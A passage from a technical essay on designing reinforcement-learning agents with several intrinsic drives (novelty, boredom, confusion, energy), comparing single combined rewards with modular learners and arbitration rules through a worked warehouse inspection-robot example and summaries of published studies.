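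Of the 57 people in the analysis, 30 could draw the whole path from the traps to the image just before the goal, so the participants were not simply lost. The researchers then fitted learning agents to the participants' choices. An agent that sought novelty matched most people better than agents that sought information gain or surprise, or that had no intrinsic reward. It predicted individual clicks correctly over 40 per cent of the time in the first round and over 60 per cent in the fifth, against 33 per cent by chance. The fitted model has 27 free parameters, and the researchers describe it as more a summary of the data than a theory of how people think. The task also had no penalty for a wasted click beyond the participant's time.

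Novelty drew people into the random region here, but novelty-seeking agents in Gruaz's worlds did not get stuck in the stochastic room. The number of random states probably accounts for the difference. For example, if after 300 steps a person has seen one image on the main path 60 times and one of the 50 random images 3 times, the images' novelty scores are 1.6 and 4.6, respectively. Because visits are spread over 50 random images, each stays fairly new for a long time. Gruaz's stochastic room had only 16 states, which soon became as familiar as the other states.

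The inspection robot's behavior depends on how a state is defined. If a state is a location, the aisle with the broken sensor loses its novelty after a few visits. If the state includes the temperature reading, every random number creates a new state, and the robot may never leave.

### Boredom as low error or a missed set point

The simplest boredom signal is low prediction error. It takes little computation, but it penalises the robot for predicting well. An operator may want the robot to keep watching a familiar rack because any change there would matter. The inspection robot's own signal, which measures how long the robot has gone without learning anything from its readings, has the same drawback and reacts more slowly.

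In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) offer a different account, drawn from human psychology. They propose that people try to keep their mental engagement within a preferred range and that boredom is one of several signals that they have left it. In the terms used for the battery, engagement would be a need and boredom would signal a deficit. Wu describes a related idea of Berlyne's, that too little stimulation produces boredom or inaction and too much produces aversion or withdrawal.

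Trudel and colleagues go further than Berlyne in holding that both monotonous and chaotic tasks can cause boredom. A monotonous task gives people too little to think about, and people give up trying to make sense of a chaotic one. In one study they cite, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that made them win or lose every round, and those who felt either a great deal of control or very little reported the most boredom. In another, which used a kind of air traffic control task, boredom was highest at the easiest and hardest settings. Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that such studies measure engagement only indirectly.

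The preferred range can also shift. Someone who has come to expect constant stimulation may set it so high that hardly any activity falls within it, which is how the account explains people who are bored most of the time. The account also includes anticipation, since a person can remember a boring situation and avoid it, much as a robot can recharge before its battery runs low.

The proposal contains no equation, so a designer has to supply one. For example, engagement could be learning progress per visit, with a set point of 0.2, and boredom could be how far engagement falls below that point. The familiar aisle and the broken sensor both give progress of 0, so both produce boredom of 0.2, while the learnable aisle produces no boredom. This agrees with Trudel and colleagues but removes the distinction in the earlier table, where the broken sensor caused confusion. One boredom signal is enough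 if the robot only has to leave unproductive places, but if it has to tell the operator that a sensor is faulty, it also needs the level of the error.

### Boredom as the lost value of known outcomes

Yu and colleagues define boredom through *devaluation*, a term from animal learning. A rat that has eaten its fill of one food works less hard for it. Similarly, an outcome should lose value for an agent that already knows it. Their algorithm, Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients, links boredom and curiosity in a loop. They compare this to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog learns where the throws land, the child has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting.

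The loop has five steps:

1. A *forward model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and the chosen action. It stands for the thrower's knowledge of where each throw will go.
2. A *meta-model* learns to predict the next state from the current state alone. It does not know the action, so it learns what the agent usually brings about from there. It stands for the catcher.
3. The program measures the gap between the two predictions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training the meta-model shrinks this gap, and that shrinking is devaluation. An outcome the meta-model can already predict has become boring.
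4. The agent's reward is the *devaluation progress*, the gap before the meta-model's update minus the gap after it.
5. A value function estimates the future total of these rewards, and the policy shifts towards actions that increase it. The new actions produce outcomes that the meta-model does not expect, and the loop begins again.

Boredom can change which way the inspection robot turns at a junction. Suppose its forward model predicts that a left turn leads to aisle 1 and a right turn to aisle 2, while its meta-model at first gives each aisle a probability of 0.5. The robot turns left, and the meta-model's probability for aisle 1 rises to 0.8. The gap falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a reward of 0.47. After many left turns the probability has reached 0.99, and an update to 0.995 gives a reward of only 0.005. If the robot then turns right, the gap is 5.3 because the meta-model gave aisle 2 a probability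 of 0.005. If one update raises that probability to 0.1, the gap falls to 2.3, a reward of 3.0.

The agent has to be rewarded for progress, not for the size of the gap. Yu and colleagues argue that if an agent sought a large gap while the meta-model and the policy updated in turn, it would choose from an ever narrower set of actions until it repeated one. Rewarding the change in the gap avoids this because an outcome stops producing reward once the meta-model has caught up with it.

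They tested the algorithm in a simulator in which an agent moves around a square that contains one attracting point and several repelling ones. The agent chose among 121 accelerations for 30,000 steps and then trained its forward model on the collected data for another 30,000. There was no external reward. The team ran each design 128 times and measured how well the final forward model predicted movements drawn evenly from the whole range of states and actions:

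| Design | Mean error after training |
|---|---|
| Forward model trained on evenly sampled data | 0.84% |
| Full algorithm, with boredom | 1.24% |
| Reward from the forward model's learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards drawn at random from the full algorithm's runs, matched by time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards from one fixed distribution | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.1% |

Any sensible reward worked far better than random actions, because a randomly moving agent got stuck near the attracting point. The advantage of boredom over ordinary learning progress was statistically clear but small, at about 0.05 percentage points. Yu and colleagues call the learning-progress reward "predictive error-driven", but it rewards the fall in error, so the experiment did not compare boredom with raw prediction error.

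The agents in the row with borrowed rewards received rewards of realistic size for that point in the run, but each reward was drawn at random and so was unrelated to the action just taken. These agents also had no value function, yet they came within 0.06 points of the full algorithm. In this simulator, much of the benefit seems to come from rewards that change over time in the right way, and only a little from tying them to the right actions.

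The simulator also contained no randomness, so the benchmark did not test how the algorithm handles a noisy television. In theory, it should handle noise that the agent's actions do not affect, because both models would learn the same spread of outcomes, the gap would close and the reward would stop. That requires a forward model that represents randomness correctly, but the team's version used only average predictions. Calculating the gap also involves matrix operations, and the amount of computation they need grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. The test had four variables, while a camera image has thousands. For larger problems, Yu and colleagues suggest a reward that uses prediction error instead, though this would make the agent somewhat less curious.

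### Confusion

None of the six rewards in Gruaz's comparison measures confusion, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Trudel and colleagues define it, so designers have no agreed formula to adopt from this work. Two candidate formulas follow from the quantities above, and they behave differently.

One is high prediction error without progress, as in the table of three aisles. It needs several visits, because progress is a comparison over time. The other is conflict between beliefs, which the robot can compute from a single reading:

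conflict = difference between two estimates / their combined uncertainty

At the start of the inspection robot example, the robot measured a rack at 31 degrees when its model predicted 19. If the sensor and the model are each uncertain by 1 degree, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the conflict is 8.5. If each is uncertain by 6 degrees, the conflict is only 1.4, and the same 12-degree difference is hardly worth investigating. The robot's confusion signal rose at once, so it must measure conflict.

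Researchers also disagree about what a confused agent should do. Berlyne counted conflict among the things that arouse curiosity, which suggests that the agent should approach whatever confuses it. According to Trudel and colleagues, people who cannot make sense of something eventually get bored and leave. Trudel and colleagues also describe a recent computational model in which rising mental effort shifts an agent from exploring back to checking what it already believes. Repeating a puzzling measurement is an example of such checking.

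The inspection robot could use both candidates in turn. A conflict of 8.5 makes it measure again. If the next readings are 31, 31 and 31, the model adjusts, the error falls and the rack is probably overheating. If they are 12, 27 and 8, the error stays high, and after a set number of attempts the robot reports a faulty sensor and moves on. The robot will sometimes be wrong, for example when a rack warms up whenever a delivery blocks its air vent. Without data on deliveries, the temperature changes look random, and more measurements of the rack alone will not correct that.

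## One combined reward or a separate learner for each signal

Once the inspection robot has formulas for its four signals, its designer has to decide when to combine them. The designer can merge the signals into a single reward before learning begins, so that the robot learns one value for each action. Alternatively, each signal can have its own module, with its own reward and action values, and the robot combines those values only when it chooses an action. For example, the modules might value recharging at 5 for energy, 0 for curiosity, 1 for boredom and −1 for confusion. A robot with a single learner would store only the total, 5.

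The drive-reduction formula combines needs into one reward before learning, and designers of other kinds of agent also combine rewards. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information and then answer a question. Their reward is the score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in the search. The progress score gives the agent something to learn from when all its answers to a question score the same. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one, however good the search was. But a better answer can still earn less than a worse one. An answer that scores 0.9 after a search with no progress earns 0.9, while one that scores 0.7 after a perfect search earns 0.95.

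### The case for a single reward

The theoretical case for merging the signals starts from Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also thought that methods built for several objectives solve special cases and seldom generalise.

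Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum can make some good compromises impossible to select. Suppose three patrol plans have these scores:

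| Plan | Scanning | Battery care |
|---|---|---|
| Scan constantly | 10 | 0 |
| Stay near the dock | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced patrol | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced patrol always scores 4 and one of the other plans always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced patrol, even if the operator needs at least 3 on both measures.

This objection applies to weighted sums, but a single reward can take other forms, such as the drive-reduction formula with its exponents. A designer could also reward the robot for any rise in the lower of its two running totals, provided that the state includes both totals. The balanced patrol would then earn 4, and the other two plans would earn nothing.

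Strict priorities are harder to express. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a rule that always puts one objective first and uses another only to break ties. But when the range of outcomes is limited, a large enough weight on the first objective has the same effect. For example, if a robot can earn at most 100 points for scanning on a patrol and measures its battery reserve in whole points, a weight of 101 per point of reserve always puts the reserve first.

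Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that observes each reward separately adapts faster when priorities change, because it can learn about goals that currently count for little. An agent that sees only the total has no record of those goals. The researchers also cite biological evidence that animals have separate systems for pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This shows how animals evolved, but not that a single reward could never produce the same behaviour.

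### What a reward can express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, and there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this and gives efficient algorithms that check whether a task is expressible and, if it is, construct a suitable reward.

An invented case shows how this can happen. On every patrol the robot passes junction A and then junction B, and turns left or right at each. The operator accepts two left turns or two right turns, but no mixture. The robot's state at junction B does not include its turn at A, so the designer can set only four rewards, one for each turn at each junction. The totals for the two acceptable patrols add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the totals for the two mixed patrols, so the acceptable patrols cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

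Two separate rewards solve the problem. One gives +1 for turning left at A and −1 for turning left at B, and the other does the reverse. The operator accepts any patrol in which neither total is negative. Both acceptable patrols score 0 on each reward, while each mixed patrol scores −1 on one of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for policies that always choose the same action in the same state, some set of rewards can always pick out exactly the acceptable ones, but it gives no algorithm for checking its conditions. A simpler solution in the warehouse is to add the earlier turn to the state, so that a single reward for matching turns is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

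None of this favours an agent that just adds up its modules' action values. If each module correctly predicts its own future reward, the predictions add up to the value of the summed reward, so the agent is still maximising a sum. Any advantage it has over a single learner must come from how its modules learn.

### Four needs in a grid world

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated near a different corner. An agent saw the resource levels in the 3 × 3 patch around it and the levels of its own four needs. Every need started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agents learned during a single run of 30,000 steps.

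The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and its reward came from the drive-reduction formula with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with the same inputs as the single learner but a reward based on only one need. The agent added up the four networks' values for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, so neither had an advantage in size.

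To test exploration, the team lowered the agents' chance of making a random move from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with all of them. With a one-step period, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between modules produces exploration by itself, because when one need determines the route, the other modules gain experience of places their own values would not have led the agent to.

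To test robustness, the researchers fixed one need at 20 halfway through the run, a level that neither agent had met before and that its actions could not change. Over 50 runs of each design, the modular agent kept the other three needs steady, while the single learner's control of them was badly disturbed and did not clearly recover. Before the change, the modular agent had also stabilised sooner.

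### How far the result extends

The two designs in the clamping test differed in their rewards as well as their architecture. Each module's formula contains only one need, so n = 4 and m = 2 square the deficit, and the four modules' rewards add up to the reduction in squared distance. The single learner's formula instead takes the square root of a sum over all four needs. Suppose one need is clamped at 20, a deficit of 15, while another is one unit from its set point and the other two are on target. The clamped need contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum, so correcting the second need reduces D from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The same correction earns the modular agent a reward of 1.

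The clamp removed nearly all of the single learner's incentive to look after its other needs. This may explain much of its failure, and repeating the comparison with squared distance as the single learner's reward would show how much. The objection applies less to the exploration result, because when all four deficits are equal, the single learner's reward for a small improvement is half the module's, which is a much smaller difference than under the clamp.

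The discount factor of 0.5 also limits what the experiment can show. Dulberg and colleagues chose it because the single learner performed best with it, which was fair to the weaker design. But at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value. Agents can get by with such a short horizon in the grid world because a need at its set point takes 1,250 steps to fall to zero and no agent dies. The inspection robot has a smaller margin for error, and at 0.5 it chose two more scans over recharging.

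The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that separate learners can need less deliberate exploration when resources are nearby and mistakes do little harm. It is weak evidence about agents that have to plan far ahead.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) extends the comparison to a variety of simulated environments and to more needs. It again reports that modular agents explored without outside prompting and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages to the exploration itself and to more efficient internal representations. These results make the general claim more plausible, although they too come from simulations. A single learner can also keep exploring. Laurencon and colleagues report that theirs went on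 searching for and consuming both of its resources.

Dividing the network may help even without a separate reward for each part. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller made of specialised subsystems on navigating while avoiding a predator, a task in which the most important objective keeps changing. The controller earned a higher average return than a centralised network with the same kind of memory. The paper suggests that specialisation reduced interference between incompatible drives. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparisons used only three or six training runs per design.

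### The illusion of control

In a modular agent that uses Q-learning, each module applies the update rule to its own reward and estimates future reward as if the agent will always take the action that is best for that module. But arbitration may select an action that suits another module, so each module overestimates its future reward, an error called the *illusion of control*.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding up the values from separate learners can make an agent stand still for ever. Suppose the robot can charge, explore or wait. Charging and exploring each give a reward of 1 and end the run. The energy module gives waiting a value of γ × 1, calculated as if the robot will charge at the next step, and the curiosity module does the same for exploring. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, waiting has a total value of 1.8, compared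 with 1 for charging or exploring. The robot therefore waits, and it keeps waiting because the calculation is the same at every step.

The robot gets stuck like the donkey in the old puzzle, which starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty, but the robot waits because it assigns a clearly higher value to waiting than to pursuing either reward. Unequal rewards can also trap it. The trap arises whenever γ is greater than the larger reward's share of the total, so rewards of 3 and 1 trap the robot if γ is above 0.75.

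The threshold is 0.5 with two equal rewards and 0.25 with four. Dulberg's experiment used a discount factor of 0.5. Neither threshold applies directly to its grid world, because using one resource there does not end the run, but a low discount factor still reduces every module's error about the future. The experiment therefore tested the flawed method, ordinary Q-learning, under fairly mild conditions.

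Laroche and colleagues prove that the trap cannot occur if no action ever leaves a module worse off than wasting one turn would. A scheduler that advances one job at a time may meet this condition, but a moving robot generally does not, because a step towards the dock can take it further from an unexplored aisle.

### Learning from the action actually taken

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a remedy that changes how each module learns. The modules use Sarsa, a method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It replaces the best next value in the Q-learning formula with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

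new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action taken − old value)

Each Sarsa module predicts only its own reward, given how the whole agent behaves. Russell and Zimdars show that adding up these modules' values leads to the best policy for the combined reward, while adding up the values of separately trained Q-learning modules does not.

A choice over two steps shows the difference. The robot can enter a nearby bay with a weak charger and a few unread racks, which gives both energy and curiosity a reward of 6 and ends the run. Or it can drive down a corridor, earning nothing on the way, to a junction where it must choose between a fast charger worth 10 to energy and a new aisle worth 8 to curiosity. Either choice at the junction ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the modules' values at the first step are:

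| First action | Learning method | Energy | Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby bay | Either | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Corridor | Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Corridor | Sarsa | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 |

The Q-learning robot takes the corridor because its total counts both the charger and the new aisle, although it can have only one of them at the junction. It chooses the charger there, and the trip is worth 9. The Sarsa robot also chooses the charger at the junction, so its curiosity module learns that the corridor leads to no curiosity reward, and the robot enters the nearby bay instead. With γ at 0.5, the Q-learning total for the corridor would be only 5 + 4 = 9, and both robots would choose correctly. A test at a low discount factor can therefore miss the fault.

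Sarsa takes time to correct a bad estimate. If the curiosity module's estimate starts at 7.2 and α is 0.1, each trip down the corridor to the charger reduces that estimate by a tenth, and the corridor's total drops below 12 after nine trips.

In a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, Laroche and colleagues found that modules trained separately with Q-learning became very unstable once the researchers added noise. Modules that learned from the agent's chosen action reached similar scores and tolerated the noise. Earlier work by van Seijen and colleagues on the same game had found that separately trained modules learned faster and reached a better policy than several single-network designs. The harm from the illusion of control therefore depends on the task, and some modular agents perform well despite it.

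The remedy also removes much of the difference between the two designs. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every module sees the full state and updates towards the combined agent's best action, the result matches ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. Dulberg and colleagues did not test whether their exploration benefit remains when the remedy is applied.

The remaining advantage of separate learners is that each has fewer situations to learn about. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a simulated rabbit looking for food and avoiding a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. A single learner has to distinguish 25³, or 15,625, combinations of positions. A food module and a wolf module need to distinguish only 625 each, because neither has to track the other's object. Dulberg's modules all received the full input, so their results do not measure this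 reduction. The drawback is that when modules see only part of the state, Laroche and colleagues can no longer guarantee that learning from the agent's chosen action will settle on stable values.

Adding up values also requires the modules to use comparable scales. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit's overall performance fell, even though each module could still solve its own problem. A designer who merges rewards before learning must also make their scales comparable, but a mismatch is easier to overlook with separate modules, particularly if different people wrote them. The section "Rules for choosing one action" covers alternatives to adding.

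For the inspection robot, a single learner is simpler if the designer can specify the trade-offs in advance and the state space is small. Separate Sarsa modules make more sense if each signal depends on only a few variables, or if the operator wants to see how much each signal contributes to a decision.

### Separate needs with one final score

An agent can also keep its needs separate in its model of the world and combine them only when it compares plans. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that does this with three competing needs. It uses *active inference*, in which an agent holds probabilistic beliefs about its condition and surroundings and acts to bring about the states it is set to prefer. The agent cannot read its simulated body directly, so it estimates its needs from limited sensor data. It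 prioritizes one need, taking into account the others and nearby opportunities, and selects a plan to meet it. Fixed routines handle the remaining needs while the agent keeps reassessing which should come first.

Solms and colleagues argue that needs are not interchangeable. An animal in a burning building may be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it combined these into a total need of 16 out of 20, it could reduce the total by moving away from the flames and still suffocate. They still accept that their agent must have a single criterion for choosing between plans. They use *expected free energy*, a score that favours plans likely to reach preferred states and to reduce uncertainty. The agent computes it from a model that keeps the agent's three needs distinct.

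Their objection is strongest against a plain sum. Deficits of 10 and 0 have the same sum as deficits of 5 and 5, even if a deficit of 10 is fatal. Squaring the deficits before adding them gives 100 and 50, so a single reward can penalise the more dangerous imbalance more heavily. A large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh that penalty, so squaring does not impose a hard limit. If the model keeps the needs separate, a designer can rule out any plan likely to take one of them past its limit.

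The evidence for this agent is mostly an argument from its design. Solms and colleagues predict that it would keep returning to a place where a resource had run out but the sensor signals that once accompanied it continued, until the unmet need grew large enough to override those false signals. They do not report measurements of this behaviour or compare the agent with a single-reward or modular learner. They also argue that such an agent could plausibly have feelings, but the way it combines its needs would not establish that, even if the prediction came true.

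## Rules for choosing one action

An agent with separate modules can arbitrate between them in several ways. Suppose the inspection robot's battery is fairly low, one aisle is still unvisited and a rack has just given an odd reading. These invented action values show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Module | Recharge | New aisle | Repeat measurement | Keep scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
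| Curiosity | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Confusion | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Boredom | 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 13 | 0 |

*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes hard selection, in which one module controls the agent at each step, from soft selection, in which the agent uses a weighted combination of the modules. Under hard selection, the robot can only take an action that some module ranks highest, so it can't choose scanning in the table's example.

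### Adding values and picking the strongest

If the robot adds the values, it repeats the measurement, with a total of 13. Adding favors actions that serve several signals at once, and it can select a compromise that no module ranks highest. For example, if the energy, curiosity and confusion modules each gave scanning a value of 5 and the boredom module gave it 1, scanning would win with 16, although every module would give another action a higher value.

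The drawback is that several mild preferences can outweigh an urgent one. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a module may be unable to overcome the majority even when it faces a situation from which it can never recover. In the table, the energy module's value for recharging would have to exceed 11, with everything else unchanged, before the robot went to the dock. A well-trained energy module would also lower its values for the other actions as the danger grew, but only if it had already learned about the danger.

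A simpler rule chooses the action with the highest single value in the table. The highest is curiosity's 8, so the robot enters the new aisle, even though energy's value for this action is −4. The rule needs almost no computation, but it ignores how bad the chosen action is for the other modules. Humphrys gives an example with two modules and two actions. The first module's values for the actions are 1.1 and 1, and the second module's are 0 and 0.9. The rule selects the first action, for a total of 1.1, although the second action would give the first module nearly as much and bring the total to 1.9.

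### Greatest loss if ignored

Humphrys designed *W-learning* to catch such cases. A module's weight, W, is the amount it loses when the agent follows another module's preference. If every module has a value for every action, the modules can settle the matter within a single time step:

1. The robot starts with any module's favourite action, such as curiosity's new aisle.
2. Every other module subtracts its value for that action from its value for its own favourite. Energy loses 6 − (−4) = 10, confusion loses 7 − 2 = 5 and boredom loses nothing.
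3. Energy has the largest loss, so recharging becomes the proposed action, with a weight of 10.
4. Under this proposal, curiosity loses 8, confusion 6 and boredom 1. None of these exceeds 10, so the robot recharges.

The result is the same whichever module starts. Humphrys calls this version *negotiated* W-learning. In his original version, a module cannot evaluate another module's action in advance, so it learns its weight over time by comparing the reward it predicted for its own action with what it received when another module had control. The module in control does not update its weight. It loses nothing while in control, so updating would pull its weight towards zero until another module took over, and the competition would never end.

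In this table, W-learning does not minimise the worst unhappiness, although Humphrys describes it as doing so. It chooses recharging, which gives curiosity a loss of 8, whereas repeating the measurement would give no module a loss greater than 5. The procedure compares each challenger's loss with the loss that put the current leader in charge, and never calculates the worst loss that each action would cause. A designer who wants to minimise that loss should calculate it directly, which would make the robot repeat the measurement.

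Humphrys tested several methods in a simulated house, where a robot had to put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, pick up dirt and return to its plug. He scored each one in points per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |
| Strongest value wins | 15.3 |
| W-learning with weights for the full state | 14.9 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.6 |
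| W-learning with weights for each module's partial state | 13.4 |
| Hand-written strict priorities | 8.6 |
| Single learner | 6.3 |

Methods that let modules compete scored higher, but the comparison was uneven. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination of module rewards that gave the highest overall score, but only for W-learning and the strongest-value rule. The comparison between those two is fairer, and he considered it an open question which is better. He thought W-learning's advantage was small because his house contained few situations like the two-action example. He did not test adding the values, so the experiment gives no evidence about that rule.

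### Votes, priorities and the worst-off signal

Voting uses only the order of each module's preferences. If each module votes for its favourite, the new aisle wins with two votes, from curiosity and boredom. Boredom's slight preference for the aisle, 2 against 1, counts as much as energy's strong preference for the dock.

Ranked voting uses more of the table. Suppose each module gives 3 points to its highest-ranked action, then 2, 1 and 0, and splits the points when actions tie. Repeating the measurement wins with 8.5 points, and the new aisle gets 7.5. But removing the action that came last can change the winner. If a fault makes scanning, the last-placed action, unavailable and the modules rank the other three with 2, 1 and 0 points, the new aisle beats repeating the measurement by 5 to 4.5.

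Strict priority always follows the highest-ranked module that has a preference. With the energy module ranked first, the robot recharges. The rule is easy to explain and check, but the energy module almost always has some preference, so the robot might never leave the dock. The designer has to add a condition, such as letting the energy module take control only below 20 per cent charge.

A low-ranked activity also needs some way to get its turn. In *Related work*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Humphrys describes an animal that must eat and clean itself. When the animal is hungry, delaying feeding would cause a large loss, so the feeding module usually wins. The cleaning module wins only when the animal is very dirty and not hungry. He treats strict priority as a special case of W-learning, in which strong modules at the top stop competing when nothing relevant is happening.

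Another approach is to choose the action whose lowest score from any module is highest. Repeating the measurement has a lowest score of 1, compared with 0 for recharging, −3 for scanning and −4 for the new aisle, so the robot measures again. This rule prevents high scores from most modules from outweighing a low score from one, but it can give up a lot of total value to do so. It would select an action that every module scores at 2 over one that three modules score at 100 and the fourth at 1.

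For a robot with one critical need, a floor on that need's value is often more useful. The designer could exclude any action with an energy value below −3, then add up the values for each remaining action. This rules out the new aisle, however high its curiosity value. The floor depends on accurate energy estimates, so it may not be useful if the energy module has not learned how far away the dock is.

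### Why signals need a common scale

Suppose another engineer rewrites the curiosity module and triples its rewards. Its values become 0, 24, 12 and 3. Curiosity still ranks the four actions in the same order, but several rules now choose differently:

| Rule | Original values | Curiosity tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Repeat (13) | New aisle (24, against 21 for repeat) |
| Highest single value | New aisle (8) | New aisle (24) |
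| Negotiated W-learning | Recharge | New aisle |
| Smallest worst loss | Repeat (5) | New aisle (10) |
| Highest minimum value | Repeat (1) | Repeat (1) |
| One vote per module | New aisle (2 votes) | New aisle (2 votes) |
| Ranked votes | Repeat (8.5) | Repeat (8.5) |
| Strict priority for energy | Recharge | Recharge |

Adding drive scores treats one point of curiosity as worth one point of energy. The total has no clear meaning unless the designer has made those points equivalent. W-learning has the same problem because it compares losses across modules.

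The chosen action can depend on the zero point of a module's scale as well as its unit. Lowering all of the energy module's values by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged and lowers every total by 10, so addition still selects the repeat measurement. But the highest-minimum rule switches to recharging, because energy now has the lowest value whatever the robot does. So it was partly luck that this rule's choice stayed the same in the table.

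One fix is to rescale each module's values at every step so that they run from 0 to 1. This makes the curiosity module's original units irrelevant, but it also removes information about urgency. When the battery is nearly full, the energy module might assign 0.1 to recharging and 0 to everything else. Rescaling turns those values into 1 and 0, the same as when the battery is nearly empty.

A better method is to set the exchange rate using a situation the designer understands. Suppose the robot should be indifferent between recharging and entering the new aisle at 20 per cent charge, and the table gives the values at that charge. Considering only energy and curiosity, recharging scores 10 more than the aisle on energy, and the aisle scores 8 more on curiosity. If energy has a weight of 1, curiosity's weight should be 10/8, or 1.25. If the energy gap widens as the battery drains, the robot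 will recharge below 20 per cent and explore above it. The same calculation can set the weight of the mixture of information gain and novelty that Gruaz and colleagues recommend. However, an unusually novel aisle could produce a curiosity gap much larger than 8, so the designer still needs a cap on curiosity or a floor for energy. "Preventing constant switching and setting the balance" covers weights that the agent learns.

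Modules should also use the same discount factor, because otherwise the robot can reverse its plan even when nothing in the warehouse has changed. Suppose the curiosity module uses a γ of 0.5 and the energy module uses 0.9. The robot is approaching a junction where it can take a curiosity reward of 5 at once or an energy reward of 6 two steps later. Three steps before the junction, the energy reward is worth 3.5 and the curiosity reward 0.6, so the robot plans to charge. At the junction, they are worth 4.9 and 5, so it explores instead.

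### What the impossibility result proves

Separately written modules are useful partly because engineers can reuse them, and reuse is easier if nobody has to adjust their scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) proved that an arbitration rule cannot offer this convenience along with four other reasonable properties if the agent has three or more actions. Simpkins and Isbell list the properties:

| Property | What it requires |
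|---|---|
| Universality | The rule can handle any possible set of modules |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the agent selects it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two actions does not depend on whether another is available |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one module's values does not change the choice |
| Non-dictatorship | No module gets its way all the time |

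The proof treats the agent as a society of modules and applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective choice. The rules above illustrate the conflict. Addition is not scale-invariant. Ranked voting is, but it violates independence, as removing scanning showed. Strict priority makes energy a dictator if energy always has a preference.

The result rules out a single procedure that works for every set of modules without a common scale, but some robots with several drives can still choose well. A team that writes all four modules can agree on a scale and then add the values, which preserves the other four properties. The team can also restrict the modules to positive values, with a fixed meaning for zero, and have the robot multiply them. Tripling the curiosity values then triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. This method gives up universality because it cannot handle the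 negative values in the table.

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving the decision to a "benevolent dictator", a module that chooses which of the others to follow. Simpkins and Isbell turned this idea into an algorithm called Arbi-Q. Its arbiter is another reinforcement learner, which selects a module as its action and has its own reward for the agent's overall success. In their simulated world of a rabbit, food and a wolf, the arbiter received a reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

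Arbi-Q scored about as well as an agent that added its modules' values. It also kept its score when the wolf module's rewards were made ten times as large, a change that had lowered the adding agent's score. The arbiter doesn't take the modules' values as input, so their scale cannot distort its choices. But the arbiter's reward was also the test score, so Arbi-Q trained directly on the measure used to compare the two agents.

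The designer still has to decide how much food is worth relative to safety. Arbi-Q puts that decision in one reward, where it is easier to inspect, and a new module's rewards need not match the scale of the others. The method can also require a lot of training. If the arbiter receives the full state as input, it must learn a value for every combination of state and module. The rabbit had two modules and four actions, so its arbiter had half as many values to learn as a single learner would. The inspection robot has four of each, so its arbiter would save nothing. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues also try to combine separately written modules whose reward scales may not match.

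### Tyrrell's simulated animal

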